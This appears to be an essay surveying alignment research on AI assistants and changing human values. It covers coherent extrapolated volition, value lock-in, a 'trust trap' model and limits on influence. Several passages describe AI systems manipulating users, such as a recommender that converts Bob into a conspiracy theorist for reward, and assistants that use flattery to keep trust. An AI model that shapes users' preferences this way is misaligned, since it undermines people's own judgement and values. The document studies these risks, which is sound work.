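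If the assistant predicts that a woman will rate family life 5.75 and accepts Saturday conferences on her behalf, it may help make that prediction true. It should therefore estimate two later ratings, one if it helps her come to value family life more and one if it does not. Suppose these are 7 and 5.75. The difference is an estimate of what the help might achieve, but she cannot learn from other people's averages whether to want that change. A low estimate also doesn't show that she is wrong to try, since someone acting on what Callard calls a proleptic reason does not need to expect success.

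### Present, hoped-for and extrapolated selves

The assistant also needs to know which of the lawyer's selves to serve. With Pettigrew's weighted sum, it could count the wishes of several selves at once, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

The simplest policy is to follow what the person wants now. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can go wrong, using the example of Charlie, a therapy chatbot user who currently approves of some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained to satisfy his current preferences may encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

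One could reply that Charlie's present preferences may include a wish to be challenged, and that only the present Charlie can tell the chatbot it has misunderstood him. This is a good reply if he has such a wish, but it does not help when a person's earlier and later wishes conflict. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Each request expressed what she wanted at the time.

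The assistant could instead serve the person the lawyer hopes to become, and treat her as if she already cared more about children than about conferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit that counts against this. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, although his assistant could motivate him. If he did become a poet, he would hate it. An assistant that served his ambition would get him writing and keep him writing even though he hated it.

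Someone could answer that the assistant need not treat Derek's ambition as an order to carry on regardless. It could help him write for a summer, ask him how he finds it, and stop if he wants to. That would protect Derek if writing made him miserable, because he would notice. It would protect him less if the summer also changed his idea of a good life, since he would then judge the experiment by his new standards.

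A more ambitious proposal is to follow what people would want if they understood more. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but has not helped him.

Yudkowsky extends the idea to all of humanity and proposes it as the goal of a superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. It would act where those wishes agreed. The calculation includes people's hopes about themselves. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, Yudkowsky would not count the killing among the things Fred really wants.

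Extrapolating a person's wishes risks overruling the actual person, as Yudkowsky himself warns. He thinks people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He does not apply the same rule to a superintelligence, because an AI that grants someone a fatal wish after he ignores its warnings has not helped him.

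As a safeguard, he would have the AI prevent things much more readily than it brings them about. The harder a wish would be to explain to the person as she is now, the less it should count as a reason to make something happen, though it could still justify a warning. Where people's future wishes are unpredictable, the AI should leave their options open. An assistant that followed this rule might warn the lawyer that she would regret missing every school play, but it would not cancel her meetings to satisfy a wiser future self she would not recognise.

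The safeguard still depends on working out what the wiser woman would think. If Paul is right, "knowing more" about motherhood requires having a child, which usually changes what a person values. An AI would therefore have to decide whether to consult a version of the lawyer who had become a mother or one who had not, and the two might disagree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes the proposal as suitable only for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals.

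### Making the model come true

An assistant can also make its value model more accurate by changing the person. If it predicts that the lawyer will rate her career 8 and then fills her weeks with clients, she may well rate it 8. The assistant would then score well on a test that checked only whether its predictions came true, even though it had helped cause the rating.

Carroll and colleagues credit earlier researchers with noticing that an AI system trained to satisfy people's future preferences has an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Their own paper gives a general mathematical model of the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose the actions that earn the highest total score, and one scoring rule applies throughout. In their model the score is

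R_θ(s, a, s′),

where the action a turns the situation s into s′, and θ is the person's state of mind. The action can also change θ, and the new state of mind may score the same action differently.

For example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he dislikes them, so showing him one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. After three rounds the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, more than the system would get by leaving him alone. So the system will convert him, even though nobody programmed it to persuade anyone.

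Scoring everything by Bob's original tastes would prevent this if he started out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believed them when the system learned his tastes, it would keep showing them to him and draw him back whenever he began to lose interest. This is a case of value lock-in, in which a system entrenches the values a person had at one time. Asking Bob again every year might not help, because each year he would say he wanted more of them.

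The paper compares eight rules for deciding which of a person's judgements should count.

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any influence counts as a success if the person ends up approving |
| The person at the start | The system may prevent later changes of mind |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system cannot help them do better than that, and may still influence them badly |
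| The person at each moment, provided the system does not alter how they change | Often the system can only do nothing |
| The person now, ignoring all later effects | The system may still use tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
| One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version the person could become | Often the system can only do nothing |

Coherent extrapolated volition is an example of choosing one version of the person. The usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings is closest to judging by the person at the end, because raters score an answer after reading it, when flattery may already have influenced them.

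Making systems plan less far ahead does not remove the problem. A system that plans only one step ahead would have no incentive to convert Bob, because the first step loses 100 points. But it would have an incentive to show people clickbait, which gets attention now and reduces trust later. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every rule they examined either allows influence people would object to or is too cautious to be useful. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem.

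### A slower kind of lock-in

Lock-in could also happen without any incentive to change the user. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes an imagined world where circumstances keep changing, and the values that suit them change too. People gradually adapt, but each person has an assistant that represents their values as a running average of the past and pulls them slightly back towards it.

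For one person and one assistant, the number of time steps by which the person lags behind the changing circumstances settles at

lag = (α + λ) / (λw).

Here α is how strongly the assistant influences the person, λ is how fast it updates its picture of them, and w is how fast the person adapts. The table uses the paper's standard value for w, 0.05.

| Assistant's influence (α) | Speed of updating (λ) | Lag in time steps |
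|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |

Strong influence and slow updating together make the person lag six times as far behind as someone without an assistant. She might not notice, because the gap between her values and the assistant's model of them is 1/λ steps, however strong the influence. With λ at 0.1, the gap is 10 steps whether she lags by 40 or by 120. The model therefore seems equally accurate in both cases, and she goes on trusting the assistant. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap" and show that flattery would make it harder to escape.

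The effect could spread to institutions if they follow what most people value. Suppose institutions respond to people as fast as people adapt to them, while some outside force such as technology pushes both forward. By the paper's formula, society would then move at half that force's speed without assistants, and at a third of its speed with assistants whose influence equals their speed of updating.

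The model's assumptions guarantee much of this result. The model defines success as having values that fit present circumstances, so an assistant that pulls people towards their past values must do harm. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are worth resisting, such as the erosion of human rights, and that their model cannot distinguish these from progress. The lawyer's case raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If her firm comes to reward people who are never at home, the values that suit the firm may be worse than the ones she had before.

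### Legitimate and illegitimate change

An assistant cannot avoid the issue by trying to leave people's values alone. Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI alignment has to guard against AI systems causing illegitimate changes in people's values and also against their preventing legitimate ones. The argument, which also appears in the workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, assumes that values are malleable, that some changes are problematic and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change.

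Research on persuasion supports the last of these claims, at least for opinions. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's views on policy shifted after they wrote with the help of an opinionated language model. In another, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. The AI changed people's minds in both experiments, though most people would welcome the second result.

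Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics as Bob's case can make the influence seem desirable. A boy might hate his first piano lessons (−100) and love the later ones (+100), and few people would accuse his teacher of manipulating him. To judge whether a change was legitimate, one has to know how it came about as well as how the person felt before and after.

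Ammann suggests asking how far the person determined the change herself. By this standard, the lawyer's Saturdays with her friend's son look legitimate, because she chose them in order to change and can see how they are changing her. The change would look less legitimate if the assistant quietly hid her invitations to conferences until she lost interest in them, even if she ended up with the same values. The standard is less clear when a person binds her later self. Alice chose freely both when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests and when she asked for the fast food.

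### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

Asking people repeatedly is the only remedy here that researchers have tried on real people, and they used it only to measure change. The kidney study showed that repetition can reveal which answers are steady, but it did not test whether a model that kept updating would serve people better. Answering hundreds of similar questions may also have caused some of the changes the study recorded. And repeated questions would not expose an influence like the one on Bob, because his answers would be consistent once he had changed.

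Kanwal and Tran propose several limits on what an assistant may do to improve someone's life. One is that the person should still endorse the result when she looks back. That limit alone would permit too much, since Bob would endorse his conversion. Harman's argument about the young mother raises a related doubt, because her gladness depends on having made the choice.

Kanwal and Tran therefore also limit how far and how fast an assistant may move someone's preferences, compared with a baseline such as having no assistant. In the illustration, help raised the lawyer's later rating of family life from 5.75 to 7. Compared with having no assistant, that is an influence of 1.25 points, so a limit of 1 point would rule out the help even though she had asked for it. If the baseline were a good friend who would have encouraged her just as effectively, the assistant's influence would be zero. Kanwal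 and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the context, and for education they suggest a human tutor. They don't specify the size of the limits and report no tests.

They would also have an assistant keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants, much as Yudkowsky proposed for humanity. The assistant could keep the lawyer's Saturdays free for three months and then ask whether to continue. Neither paper tests this kind of reversible help, and some effects would still be hard to undo. The lawyer can start going to conferences again in the fourth month, but a client she would have met at one may have hired somebody else. An open option can also give little protection, as with Bob, who can stop watching conspiracy videos whenever he likes but no longer wants to.

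Carroll and colleagues consider the strictest limit, which lets an AI act only if every version of the person it could bring about would judge the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. They worked out the rule's implications in small invented examples and did not test it on people. In Bob's case, the rule doesn't allow the system to take any action. It would probably also stop an assistant from helping the lawyer, since she could become someone who would resent every missed conference.

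Tomašev and colleagues tested a more flexible limit, but only in a simulation. When circumstances changed suddenly, the assistant reduced its influence until the person had adapted. This worked properly only if the assistant also updated its picture of the person faster. Otherwise, once its influence returned, it pulled her back toward the old picture. To apply the method, an assistant would have to know which values the new circumstances called for, and the researchers say that in practice it would need to rely on indirect signals.

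A trial with real people would need a comparison group with the same hopes and no assistant. Without one, researchers could not tell how much the assistant had changed anyone. It would also help to ask participants for their verdict some months after they stopped using the assistant, when it could no longer directly influence their answers.
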